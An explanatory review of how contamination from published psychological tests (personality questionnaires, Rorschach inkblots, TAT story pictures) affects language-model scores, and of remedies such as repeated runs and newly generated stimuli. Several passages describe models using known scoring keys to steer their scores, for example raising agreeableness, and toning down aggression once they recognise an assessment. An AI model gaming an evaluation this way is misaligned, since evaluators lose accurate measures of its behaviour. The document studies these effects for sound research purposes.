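# Testing language models with psychological tests they may already have seen: controlled sampling, repeated administration and unseen stimuli

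## Why a published psychological test is hard to interpret when a language model takes it

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting, one fragment at a time, how a text will continue. Since the early 2020s, psychologists and computer scientists have given these models psychological tests written for people, such as personality questionnaires, inkblots, and short stories followed by a question about a character's false belief. Some researchers want to know how a model tends to behave, and others want to know whether it can work out what people think and feel. But most of these tests are public, often along with their scoring instructions and decades of results, and the models learned to write largely from public text. A model that scores as outgoing, or that solves every false-belief story, may be repeating something from its training.

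This problem is usually called contamination. It means that a model's training data contains the test's items, scoring rules or typical results, or close copies of them. An item is a single thing the test presents, such as a questionnaire statement or a story with a question.

### From text to answers, and from answers to a score

A language model is first trained on a large collection of text, which software splits into tokens (words, parts of words and symbols). Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any kind of text, and it can reproduce some passages word for word, especially those that appear often in the training text. Developers then have annotators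 compare responses and train the model further to produce the kind they prefer. When someone asks the model a question, software draws each token of the answer from the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

A questionnaire turns answers into a number by a fixed rule. For example, the International Personality Item Pool, a free collection of questionnaire statements that went online in 1998, includes a ten-item extraversion scale, listed in *The Items in the 7 Preliminary IPIP Scales Measuring the 7 Factors*. Agreeing with five of the items, such as "Make friends easily", raises the extraversion score, while agreeing with the other five, such as "Don't talk a lot", lowers it. *Converting IPIP Item Responses to Scale Scores* gives the scoring rule. Answers to the first five items earn from 1 point for "Very Inaccurate" to 5 for "Very Accurate", answers to the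 other five earn from 5 points down to 1 on the same scale, and the score is the sum.

Scores on this scale therefore run from 10 to 50. A respondent who marks all ten statements as very accurate, although several contradict each other, gets 25 points from the five scored directly and 5 from the five scored in reverse. The total is 30, the middle of the range. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review for the Annual Review of Psychology, cites models that similarly agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert".

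A total of 34 on a personality scale means little until someone compares it with norms, the distribution of human scores. *Interpreting Individual IPIP Scale Scores*, a guide from the International Personality Item Pool, suggests taking a sample of people, usually of the same sex and a similar age, and calling any score within half a standard deviation of their mean "average". If the scores follow a bell curve, about 38 per cent of people fall in that band. A language model has no sex or age, so the tester must first decide which people to compare it with. Ability tests, such as sets of false-belief stories, are simpler to score because the scorer counts the right answers.

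### How the tests get into the training data

Most developers do not publish their models' training data, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on a family of open models, lists 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents in the main stage of training. Web pages supplied 76.1 per cent of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6 per cent (83.8 million documents) and code from GitHub 6.89 per cent. Psychological tests appear in all three kinds of source.

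The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) alone offers over 3,000 statements and more than 250 scales, all in the public domain, so anyone may copy, edit or translate them. *A Table Showing Which IPIP Items are Currently Assigned to Which Scales* describes a linked spreadsheet that matches statements to the traits they score. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's page on the *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* shows which trait each of the questionnaire's 44 items belongs to and which items need reverse scoring. The University of Texas at Austin's *Ten Item Personality Measure (TIPI)* page adds norms and a worked example for extraversion. Test-preparation sites coach job applicants on similar questions.

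Journals and textbooks also publish test materials. The supplementary materials to Kajonius and Johnson's *Assessing the structure of the Five Factor Model of Personality* include the scoring key for two long questionnaires and the item responses of 20,993 people. A textbook page from the publisher Macmillan prints a ten-item questionnaire with scoring instructions that wrongly reverse both 1 and 2 to 5, and both 4 and 5 to 1, so what a model learns about a test may be inaccurate. A single manual page for a shared dataset in the programming language R, *Data of the Openness scale of a personality test*, lists five items, states which two to reverse and documents the accompanying human data.

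Cleaning the training data does not solve the problem. The Olmo team deleted duplicate documents and, within web text, repeated strings of 500 bytes or more, but kept at least one copy of each. A single questionnaire statement is a few dozen bytes long, so it would normally remain in each distinct article that quotes it.

Contamination is therefore likely for any well-known test, but this does not prove that a given model remembers the test. A page that occurs once among billions may leave no usable trace. Even if a model remembers a test, only experiments can show whether that memory affects its answers.

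### What memory can do to a score

A model may have learned the test's items, its scoring rules or people's typical results, and each affects the model's score differently.

Memory of the items matters most when they have right answers, because textbooks tend to print the answer close to the problem. A model that recalls both answers correctly without doing the reasoning. The same memory can make it lose a point if a researcher changes one detail so that the correct answer flips and the model still gives the old one. Questionnaire statements have no right answer, and remembering one would most likely shift the model's response towards whatever answer usually appeared near it in the training text, whether high or low.

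A model that knows a test's scoring rules can use them to raise or lower its score. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) asked models for answers that would earn the lowest, middle or highest score on each item, and the most capable models came close to all three targets. A model that has learned to sound pleasant could use this knowledge to raise its agreeableness score and lower its neuroticism score. Much of this doesn't require remembering the test, since it is easy to see that an item like "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" measures extraversion. People worried about similar cheating before language models existed. According to the history page of the International Personality Item Pool, there were concerns in its early years that job applicants would use the published scoring keys to cheat on commercial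 tests.

Knowledge of a test's typical results pulls a model's score towards the published average, or towards whatever profile the literature describes. This lowers the score of a model that would otherwise score above that average. Some reasoning problems are famous because most people get them wrong, and a model that reproduces the usual human answer will get them wrong too.

So a high score is not a sign of contamination, and a low or ordinary one does not rule it out.

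### Recall and transfer

A language model's general tendency to sound outgoing differs from a learned answer to one test item, even though both come from training, because the tendency extends to new statements. Suppose two models both mark "Make friends easily" as very accurate. They are then given fifty unpublished statements, such as "At a wedding where I knew no one, I would end up talking to the next table." If one model keeps giving the outgoing answer while the other's answers scatter, the first has a tendency that can be used to predict what it will write next, whereas the second had only learned to associate an answer with the published statement.

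A genuine response pattern is a tendency that carries over to new items for the same construct (the psychological property a test is meant to measure) and so does not depend on remembering particular items. A model can meet this standard without having a personality. Lin's standard is stricter. Under the account of validity used in the review, the property must be present in the system, and changes in it must cause changes in the score. In Lin's view, a model that reliably scores as agreeable may only be reproducing the statistical centre of its training text. Such a model could still show a genuine response pattern as defined here.

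Knowledge of the construct also transfers to new items, which is a harder problem. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, used three international workplace questionnaires in Lithuanian translation. It acknowledges that a model that had seen the English originals might apply what it knew about the construct to Lithuanian items whose wording it had never seen. So although new items can rule out memory of the old ones, they cannot show whether a model is answering from a general disposition or from a general idea of what, say, extraversion tests look for.

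### What each remedy can reach

Researchers have proposed three remedies: controlling how the software samples answers, giving the test many times, and using stimuli the model has not seen. A simple equation helps distinguish their effects.

*observed score = tendency + effect of remembering this item set + difficulty of this item set + effect of wording + random variation between runs*

Difficulty has its everyday meaning in an ability test, but a questionnaire item is more difficult the fewer people give it a high-scoring answer. For example, fewer people will agree that they are the life of every party than that they sometimes enjoy company.

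In an invented example, a model's tendency toward extraversion contributes 30 points to its score on the ten-item extraversion scale. Memory of the published items adds 4 points, this set of items adds 1 compared with a neutral set, and the phrasing of the instructions subtracts 2. The total is 33, and scores from single runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 3.

Controlling sampling settings such as temperature affects the random variation, and so does giving the test many times in fresh sessions. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so after 100 runs it is 3 divided by 10, or 0.3 points. This helps because, as Lin points out, unreliable scores cannot correlate strongly with anything; a test-retest reliability of 0.40 (how closely scores agree when the same test is given again) caps the correlation at about 0.63, even with a perfectly measured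 criterion. But repetition cannot remove the effects of memory, difficulty and wording, which are the same in every run, so the average settles at 33 even though the tendency is 30.

If unseen stimuli were absent from the training data, memory of those items adds nothing to the model's score. But the new items may also differ in difficulty from the originals. Suppose the average drops from 33 to 28, with four points lost because the model can't rely on memory and one because the new items are harder. The researcher sees only the five-point drop. To separate the two effects, the researcher can give both sets to people who know neither. If people also score one point lower on the new set, the researcher can subtract that point, provided that the difference in difficulty is the same for the model as for people. That assumption may not hold. Parallel forms, which are differently worded versions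 of a test meant to measure the same thing equally well, have already been partly matched for difficulty, but the matching was done with people.

Rewording the old items falls somewhere in between. Averaging over many wordings shrinks the wording term, at least if the wordings shift scores in different directions. A thorough rewrite may also weaken the effect of memory, but a light paraphrase may leave it almost intact.

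The equation oversimplifies how the models behave by treating its terms as separate amounts that add up. Memory may also make answers less variable. Answers to Big Five personality questionnaires from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, varied less across thousands of prompt variations than people's answers do. Lin suggests that this low variance may come from textual associations that familiar items trigger. If so, a small spread between runs could itself be a sign of contamination.

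### From an early warning to a recognised threat

Hagendorff's *Machine Psychology* (2023), an early proposal to study language models as if they were participants in psychology experiments, recommends avoiding contamination by giving established tasks new wordings, agents, orders and actions, and by using many prompts rather than one. This is good advice, though changing the actions in a story can also change its difficulty. A larger team rewrote the paper in 2024, according to the University of Stuttgart's *New Publication* (2024), so two rather different texts share the title.

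In *Is Machine Psychology Here?*, Löhn and colleagues (2024) set out seven requirements for giving human tests to language models and assessed 25 recent studies against them. They found that the studies lacked suitable methods for checking reliability and construct validity (whether a score reflects the property it is supposed to reflect). Nobody knew how strongly contamination and other irrelevant influences had affected the scores, and many of the studies were impossible to reproduce. In terms of the equation, these studies reported the observed score without estimating the memory term.

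Lin's review classes contamination as a threat to validity. Psychologists recognise five sources of evidence for what a score means: the content of the test, the process that produces the answers, the internal structure of the answers, their relations to other measures, and the consequences of using the score. Lin lists "training-data/item contamination" under content, and the category covers close paraphrases and familiar test formats as well as the items themselves. Lin's example is the Big Five Inventory, whose items appear verbatim in text collected from the web.

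Content is a slightly odd category for contamination, since the same forty-four statements may work perfectly well for a person who has never read them. The problem arises from giving this particular test to this particular test-taker, and Lin also discusses its effects beyond content. Under response processes, Lin notes that a correct answer to a false-belief story may involve retrieving similar training examples, so even success is ambiguous. Contamination can also produce answers as coherent as a human personality profile, and Lin cites studies in which that coherence disappeared once the prompts moved away from familiar phrasing.

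## Inkblots and story pictures: the published cards and newly generated ones

A model that knows a questionnaire's scoring key can aim for a particular score. Projective tests look harder to game because they have no obvious right answers. The tester shows someone an ambiguous picture and asks an open question, on the theory that people's interpretations reflect their own motives and worries. In the Rorschach test, people say what they see in ten symmetrical inkblots. In the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT), they make up stories about drawings of people in unclear situations. Psychologists still disagree about how well either test works on people.

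In *AI Through the Human Lens*, Kundu and Goswami (2025) had GPT-4o and QvQ 72B write stories about 30 of the standard TAT cards. They chose the TAT partly because they thought its pictures were scarce online, which would leave models little to memorise. But the TAT dates from 1935 and the Rorschach from 1921, and large literatures on both describe the cards and people's usual answers, so a model could learn from text alone that people often see a bat in the fifth inkblot.

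### Ten inkblots, shown once

*Human Shadows in Machine Minds*, by Csigó and Cserey, published in JMIR Mental Health in April 2026, reports a Rorschach study of three language models. They showed the ten standard cards in order to GPT-4o, xAI's Grok 3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They used the companies' public chat interfaces and left all settings at the defaults, because the interfaces did not all offer the same control over sampling. Each model took the test once. Csigó and Cserey's 2025 preprint has the same counts, so the sessions took place no later than May 2025.

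The standard instruction is "What might it be?" GPT-4o answered it without trouble. In pilot trials, Grok 3 and Gemini did not always name anything codable, so the researchers gave those two models a fallback instruction to respond "as a human test-taker" and say what the picture reminded them of. The researchers also asked where in the blot the model saw what it had named, and what made it look like that.

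Csigó and Cserey coded the answers with the Comprehensive System, John Exner's scheme for the Rorschach. For each answer, the coder records a location, such as the whole blot or a commonly used part of it, and one or more determinants, the features that prompted the answer (shape, colour, shading or movement). If a test-taker sees two people dancing in the whole blot, the coder records the whole blot as the location and human movement as a determinant. Clinicians treat human movement as a sign of empathy and of the ability to imagine other people's states of mind.

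| | GPT-4o | Grok 3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Whole blot | 13 (87%) | 9 (90%) | 4 (20%) |
| Common detail | 2 (13%) | 1 (10%) | 16 (80%) |
| Human movement | 7 (47%) | 3 (30%) | 1 (5%) |
| Pure colour | 1 (7%) | 0 | 5 (25%) |
| Any human-related content | 7 (47%) | 5 (50%) | 4 (20%) |

These differences don't necessarily reflect three personalities. The preprint called Gemini the "most introverted" of the three because it mentioned people least, but the journal version omits that phrase.

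The counts are too small for that. Human movement, for example, appeared in 7 of GPT-4o's 15 responses and 3 of Grok 3's 10. If every response were an independent draw, the 95 per cent confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) would be about 25 to 70 per cent for GPT-4o and 11 to 60 per cent for Grok 3. The difference between the two models is 17 percentage points, with an interval of roughly −21 to +47, so Grok 3 could easily have the stronger tendency. Human movement appeared in 1 of Gemini's 20 responses, which gives an interval of 1 to 24 per cent, ending just below GPT-4o's.

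Even these intervals are too narrow, because the responses are not independent. A model that has just described dancers on one card can draw on that answer when it describes the next, since the conversation so far is part of its input. Several responses may also concern the same card. Statisticians allow for this with a simple correction:

*effective number of responses = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)*

Here n is the number of responses and ρ is the average correlation between two responses from the same session. Nobody knows ρ for these models. If it were 0.2, GPT-4o's 15 responses would carry about as much information as four independent ones, and the interval for human movement would run from about 13 to 83 per cent. Adding sessions would narrow the interval much more than adding responses within a session.

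Gemini was also told to answer like a person, but GPT-4o was not, so the one contrast that looks reliable may partly reflect this difference in instructions.

GPT-4o's responses disclosed prior knowledge of the test, while Grok 3's and Gemini's did not. This shows that GPT-4o recognized the test, but not whether it had memorized the particular blots or the usual answers to them. The protocol did not include a question about prior knowledge, so the other two models may have had it too. The coding can't settle whether there was contamination, because codes such as "whole blot" and "human movement" describe an answer without indicating where it came from. Comparing the answers with people's most common ones would not help much either, because a model that answers from the image of the fifth card will probably report a bat, as people often do.

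Csigó and Cserey acknowledge most of this. They write that the models may have met the blots, the interpretive language or the scoring concepts in training, and that one administration per model can't measure random variation. They had no human comparison group, and they coded by consensus without measuring how well two coders agreed. They call for human comparison data, criteria fixed in advance, repeated administrations with controlled settings and seeds, and stimuli that models are less likely to have seen, such as newly generated inkblots. The journal version is much more cautious than the preprint, which suggested that the Rorschach might join standard safety screening for AI. The preprint's stated limitation was that a model's processing is not comparable to human emotional life.

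In a side experiment, Csigó and Cserey asked a fourth model, from Anthropic, to count the responses in the transcripts. The model got Grok 3's total right and GPT-4o's wrong, and gave no total for Gemini. They concluded that general-purpose models should not code Rorschach answers until someone has validated them for the task.

### Sixty-three stories from the original cards

Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026) had already tried repetition on story pictures in *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*. They tested 15 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families on seven original TAT cards. They worded the instruction in three ways and ran each wording three times per card, always in a new conversation, which gave 63 stories per model (7 × 3 × 3).

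Dzega and colleagues had other models score the stories with the Social Cognition and Object Relations Scale (SCORS-G), which rates a story from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions. These include how complex the characters are, how well the story explains people's behaviour, and how it handles aggression. Higher ratings mean more mature functioning. To choose the raters, they looked for the group of models that agreed best with one another, then checked its members against 90 stories that trained people had already rated. The four chosen models' ratings differed from the human ratings by 0.59 to 0.66 points on average, with rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.68. They call this an excellent ability to understand TAT responses, which seems generous, since even a correlation of 0.68 leaves more than half of the variation in the rankings unexplained.

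All four raters were also among the 15 models tested, so they graded their own stories. One of them, GPT-5, had the highest average, 6.7, but two others, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored only 5.8 and 5.6, so favouritism can't explain the whole ranking. The choice of rater may matter more. Kundu and Goswami, who used Llama 3.1 405B for evaluation, report ratings mostly between 3 and 5 for GPT-4o on this scale, whereas the smaller GPT-4o-mini averaged 5.9 in the later study. The cards and instructions also differed, but the gap is large for a seven-point scale.

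The wording of the instruction made little difference. It had a detectable effect on two of the eight dimensions (p = 0.016 and p = 0.034), but neither effect would remain significant after correcting for eight tests. The confidence intervals for each model's average were narrow, and Dzega and colleagues infer that the differences between models are stable and do not come from sampling. The design supports that inference about sampling but nothing stronger, because a model that remembered a reading of a card would repeat it in every session.

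The models' stories scored lowest on card 14, a silhouette against a bright window, and card 3BM, a figure huddled on the floor beside a gun. People's stories also score lower on these two cards. Dzega and colleagues suggest that emotionally loaded, ambiguous pictures constrain people and models alike. That may be so, but the result is hard to interpret, because a model that ignored the picture and drew on the published literature about card 3BM would also produce a bleak story.

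They did not test for contamination. They mainly discuss a different concern, that models recognise a psychological assessment and tone down the aggression, and they say their design can't distinguish this from a real inability to write about aggression. For future work, they propose comparing the original cards with newly generated ones.

### Do the models know the published cards?

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPT*, tried both to measure the problem and to replace the cards. They presented GenPT, short for "generative projective testing", at the Association for Computational Linguistics meeting in July 2026.

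Their probe for contamination has three levels. They first ask a model whether it has seen the picture before and which TAT card it is. They then ask for a story and check whether it closely matches the card's classic interpretation. Finally, they ask for facts that nobody could see in the picture, such as its date or the trait it is meant to assess. They class each answer as strong or weak evidence of training on the card. The conference paper reports the share of weak answers, so the table below subtracts those figures from 100 to show the share of strong ones.

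| Answers counted as strong evidence | Identifying the card | Classic interpretation | Background facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 82% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 53% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 38% | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 60% | 59% | 93% |

These figures cast doubt on the hope that TAT pictures are too obscure to memorise, at least for GPT-4o, one of the two models Kundu and Goswami tested.

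These percentages are hard to interpret, though, because Wang and colleagues do not say how many pictures or answers each one is based on, and they report no control pictures. Without controls, we can't tell how often a model would also "recognise" a new, moody black-and-white drawing as a TAT card. Some of the questions also name the test, such as "What card number is this image from the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT)?" The printed criterion for strong evidence is that the model mentions Henry Murray, the test's co-author, or says "This is TAT card X", whether or not the number is right.

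This seems to explain the row for Qwen. Qwen almost never identified a card, yet three quarters of its answers about background facts counted as strong evidence. It may have gotten the name of the test from the questions and then repeated general information about the TAT. The middle column has the same problem described earlier for card 3BM, since a story can match the classic interpretation simply because the picture suggests it.

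Instead of these percentages, Wang and colleagues' preprint describes Gemini's responses to a single TAT picture and prints one reply. Gemini named card 12F, described a younger woman in front of an older, hooded one, and listed common interpretations, such as fear of ageing. It then remarked that such pictures are useful "when developing frameworks like GenPT (Generative Projective Testing)". A model would be unlikely to know the name of a framework that its inventors were still testing. The most likely explanation, though this is an inference, is that the session had access to the researchers' own material, perhaps through earlier chats or an uploaded draft. In that case, Gemini had a strong hint that the picture came from a projective test. The hint alone would not supply the card number, so the reply is still some evidence that Gemini recognised the card, but it is a poor test of what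 Gemini knows about the picture without such a hint.

The larger models probably contain information about the TAT cards. The evidence is weaker for inkblots because the sample questions are all about TAT pictures. The other concern is whether this information changes a model's scores, which the probe does not measure.

### New pictures with familiar readings

Wang and colleagues replaced the cards with pictures they generated using two image models, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion, and had psychologists and art experts screen them. The conference paper lists 40 story pictures and 10 inkblots, while the preprint lists 28 and 13. Both also include 97 sentence stems for the test-taker to complete. In one session, a language model gets eight story pictures, ten inkblots and twenty stems.

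The preprint calls these stimuli "contamination-free", which is fair in the narrow sense that a model trained before the pictures existed can't have memorised them. Later models may have been trained on them, because the team posted the pictures online, though with a request that nobody use them for training. Contamination also includes close copies, and the instructions given to the image generators show how close some of these pictures are to the originals. The team asked for one inkblot whose outline suggests "a large, winged creature like a bat or moth", and for others that suggest a ceremonial mask, a beetle with spread wings, or something like a pelvis or a chest x-ray. It also asked for a style resembling Rorschach's original plates, and designed the set to follow the principles of the ten original cards.

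A model that has only read about the Rorschach could answer "a bat" to a new inkblot and match what the designers intended, because the new image has the same usual reading as an original card. The image generators may also have been trained on the original cards, so some of the old composition could carry over without anyone asking for it.

The sentence stems have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues give "My father ..." as an example, and sentence-completion tests have included stems about fathers for generations. A model can still apply what it learned in training about this kind of test to new stimuli, as it can with new questionnaire items, and a symmetrical black blot on a white background is fairly easy to recognize as part of an inkblot test.

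### Scoring without norms

GenPT measures a character that the model has been told to play, not the model's own tendencies. A big advantage of this is that the tester knows the right answer in advance. Wang and colleagues used 15 fictional characters whose personality types appear in an online database. They also used simulated counselling clients with known levels of depression and suicide risk, 15 at a time.

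The assessment then runs in three stages. The "Examinee", a model playing one of these characters, responds to the pictures and stems. Another model, the "Interpreter", scores the responses with the SCORS-G for stories, a 0-to-6 scale for completed sentences, and a simplified Rorschach system for inkblots. Finally, the "Diagnostician", the same model as the Interpreter with different instructions, uses the scores and explanations to produce a result, such as a level from 1 to 5 on each of the Big Five personality traits.

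The Rorschach part depends on norms more than one might expect. One of its four scores, for cognitive processing, is

*CPS = 2P + FQo − (FQu + 3FQ⁻ + WSumCog)*

FQo counts responses that fit the blot well and are common, FQu counts unusual but defensible ones, and FQ⁻ counts distorted ones. WSumCog is a weighted total of illogical or confused responses. P is the number of popular responses, and according to the preprint, a response is popular if it is common "in the normative sample". The people in that sample saw the original cards. Nobody has collected a normative sample for the new inkblots, so there is no basis for scoring any answer to them as popular.

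In an invented example, a model gives 5 popular responses, with FQo at 10, FQu at 4, FQ⁻ at 1 and WSumCog at 3. The score is 10 + 10 − (4 + 3 + 3) = 10. If the scorer counts none of the responses as popular, the same answers score 0.

In practice the Interpreter does produce a number for P. The scoring instructions printed in the preprint describe it as an expert Rorschach coder. It receives the responses as text, labelled "Card 1", "Card 2" and so on, without the inkblots, so it can't check whether an answer fits the shape of the blot. It may well rely on memorized information about the original Card 5, where a bat is a popular response. If so, memory of the published test still affects the scores, even though the team removed its influence from the pictures. This is a conjecture, but nothing in the printed instructions would prevent it.

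Colour raises a similar problem. Half of Rorschach's original cards contain colour, but the printed style instruction for the new ones specifies black ink with grey shading. Some kinds of colour response raise the score for emotional regulation and others lower it. If all the new cards follow the instruction, a model has little chance to gain or lose those points, and its score is not comparable with a score on the originals.

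Newly generated story pictures have no norms either. The human results for cards 14 and 3BM show that the expected SCORS-G rating depends on the card. A low rating on a new picture could therefore come from the model or from the picture, and only human data can separate the two. Collecting such data is feasible. The *Library of AI-Generated Affective Images (LAI-GAI)* contains 847 generated pictures with emotional ratings from over 2,400 people in 58 countries. Projective tests would take more work, because people would have to tell stories or describe blots, and trained raters would have to code the responses.

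### How GenPT compared with questionnaires

Wang and colleagues compared GenPT with ordinary questionnaires on the same characters. Three small models took turns as Interpreter and Diagnostician, always using the same Examinee responses. The table shows the depression and suicide-risk results as numbers of clients, alongside the results expected from random guessing. MBTI is the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, which gives each person a four-letter type.

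| | Big Five levels correct | MBTI letters wrong, of 4 | Depression level correct, of 15 | Suicide-risk level correct, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 37% | 0.73 | 2 | 3 |
| GenPT with Qwen3-8B | 33% | 1.20 | 3 | 6 |
| GenPT with Phi-4-mini | 24% | 2.20 | 6 | 4 |
| GenPT with Intern-S1-mini | 29% | 1.67 | 6 | 1 |
| Random guessing | 20% | 2.00 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

The questionnaires did better on personality, and clearly so on the MBTI, where GenPT with Phi-4-mini did slightly worse than coin-tossing. Wang and colleagues explain that the questionnaire items resemble the wording of the character descriptions, so a model can match one to the other with little reasoning. That is plausible, and it has a consequence that they don't draw. Remembering the Big Five Inventory tells a model nothing about how this particular character would answer it, so contamination may matter less when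 a model plays a role than when it answers as itself. Fresh pictures do not shut out memory here in any case, because a model may already know a well-known fictional character's personality. (The two versions of the paper also disagree about the MBTI questionnaire, which has 16 items in one and 60 in the other, yet the printed results are identical.)

On mental health, GenPT comes out ahead in five of six comparisons, which the paper emphasizes, but the numbers are tiny. The best GenPT result is 6 correct out of 15, and random guessing among four levels would do at least that well about one time in seven. The questionnaires did worse than guessing. The responses were the same throughout, so the drop from 6 correct to 1 on suicide risk comes entirely from changing the model that scored them.

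Wang and colleagues also tested whether the results stayed stable when the instructions changed. They told the Examinee either that it was in a job interview and should show its best self, or that it was in a confidential counselling room and should answer honestly, and compared the results with a neutral run. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the questionnaires, kappa ranged from 0.67 to 0.85. For GenPT, it ranged from 0.20 to 0.63 on personality and from −0.42 to 0.05 on depression and suicide risk, where ten of the twelve values were negative.

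GenPT's verdict on a client's depression under one instruction did not predict its verdict under another. The authors attribute this to having only one label per client, but a small sample makes an estimate of agreement imprecise rather than reducing it to zero. A simpler reading is that most of the variation in these verdicts is noise. A second neutral run would have helped to settle the question by showing how often GenPT changes its verdict under identical conditions. A diagram in the conference paper lists test-retest stability among the evaluation criteria, but the reliability experiments only compare different conditions.

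Wang and colleagues put the most emphasis on the direction in which answers change. When the questionnaire answers on suicide changed, 71 per cent of the changes under the job-interview instruction and 88 per cent under the counselling instruction were towards lower risk. This is a real worry about questionnaires, and the counselling result is odd because that instruction asked for honesty. Wang and colleagues say that GenPT has no such systematic bias.

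Their measure is the share of changes that go in the more common direction. It can't fall below 50 per cent, and with few changes it will usually be higher by chance. With nine changes and no bias, it averages about 64 per cent. Most of GenPT's values on the mental-health tasks are near or below that level, so they are compatible with no bias. Two values are well above it, both with Intern-S1-mini as scorer. On suicide risk under the counselling instruction, the share was 78 per cent, towards higher risk. With 15 clients, that can only mean 7 changes out of 9, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five. On depression under the job-interview instruction, the share was 82 per cent, or 9 changes out of 11, towards looking healthier. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in fifteen. The questionnaire's figure for the same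 depression comparison was 52 per cent.

Wang and colleagues do not count either result as systematic bias, because they use the term only for an instrument whose answers shift in one direction but otherwise stay close to those from the neutral run. GenPT's answers on these tasks never stayed close to those from its neutral run, so it could not have met this definition, and neither could an instrument that returned random numbers.

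In the last experiment, a long counselling conversation, which ought to lower a client's depression, came before the assessment. With Qwen3-8B as scorer, GenPT's depression level shifted by an average of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.08 for the questionnaire. With Intern-S1-mini it shifted by 0.07, and with Phi-4-mini it did not shift. The abstract's "order of magnitude" claim applies to only one of the three scorers, as the body of the paper makes clear.

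None of these comparisons isolates the effect of memory. GenPT and the questionnaires differ in the age of their stimuli, but also in format and length, and GenPT adds two stages of interpretation by a model. Any of these could produce the differences in the table. To find out what memory contributes, a researcher would have to give the same models the original cards and the new ones, several times each, and have a rater score both sets without knowing which is which. People who had seen neither set would also need to take both.

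## What models remember of four widely used questionnaires

A model's memory of a questionnaire is easier to test than its memory of a picture, because the wording is fixed and a program can compare the model's version with the original. Han and colleagues did this with 21 models and four questionnaires, in a study that came out in March 2026 in the Findings of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The questionnaires were:

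- the Big Five Inventory (BFI-44), 44 short self-descriptions that measure openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism
- the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40), 40 brief portraits of people, which respondents compare with themselves and which measure ten values, such as security and power
- the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), 32 items (two of them attention checks) on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity
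- the Short Dark Triad (SD-3), 24 items in the version used here, on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy

### Five tasks

Two of the tasks concern the wording of the items. In one, the model gets only the questionnaire's name and an item's number and must write out the item. Han and colleagues discarded refusals and compared each remaining answer with the original by cosine similarity. For this measure, an embedding model turns both texts into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and the cosine is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

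In the other, the model sees an item with its most informative word masked, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved", and has to supply that word. A psychology expert chose the words. The score is the share of exact matches:

*success rate = (1/N) × Σ I(kₙ = k̂ₙ)*

N is the number of items, kₙ is the masked word, and k̂ₙ is the model's answer. I is 1 if the two words match and 0 if they don't, so "shy" would score 0.

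The other three tasks concern scoring. The model first has to match each item to the dimension it measures, choosing from a list. Suppose a questionnaire has eight extraversion items and the model assigns ten items to extraversion, including all eight. Its precision is 8/10 and its recall 8/8. These combine into

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

which here is 0.89. Han and colleagues average F1 over the dimensions. Random guessing among D dimensions gives about 1/D, or 0.2 for the BFI-44.

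Next, the model has to state how many points each answer option earns, including on reverse-scored items. The measure is the average distance between its numbers and the official ones. For random guesses on a K-point scale, the expected distance is

*(K² − 1) / (3K)*

On a five-point scale, there are 25 equally likely pairs of a true score and a guess. The two match in five pairs and differ by one point in eight, two points in six, three points in four and four points in two, so the average difference is 40/25 = 1.6 points. On a six-point scale it is 1.94.

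In the last task, mentioned earlier, the model aims for the lowest, middle or highest score on each item. A random answer on a five-point scale misses these targets by 2, 1.2 and 2 points on average, or 1.73 overall. On a six-point scale, the overall average miss is 2.17 points.

The table gives the results averaged over the four questionnaires. On the last two rows, lower is better.

| | Baseline | All 21 models | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
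|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding an item (similarity) | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Filling in the keyword (share correct) | no chance level | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Matching item to dimension (F1) | 0.10 to 0.33 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Scoring the options (error) | 1.60 or 1.94 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.34 | 2.29 |
| Hitting a target score (error) | 1.73 or 2.17 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

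### Memory of the wording

As a baseline for how well models rebuild items, Han and colleagues measured how similar each item is to a short description of the trait or value behind it. The average similarity was 0.32. The typical model's attempt scored 0.31, so it was no closer to the real item than a generic definition.

The typical model may still have memorized some of the items. A model that could reproduce all 44 statements but in the wrong order would do badly, because the prompt identifies an item only by its number. A good result is much more informative, because the number 17 gives no clue to what the seventeenth statement is.

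GPT-5 rebuilt the BFI-44 items very well. Its similarity was 0.67, and a second model rated the rebuilt items' closeness in meaning at 5.74 on average on a six-point scale. GPT-5 refused about one request in seven, but nearly all its other answers for this questionnaire had the right meaning. On the MFQ, its similarity was only 0.31, against a baseline of 0.30, and its rating was 2.12.

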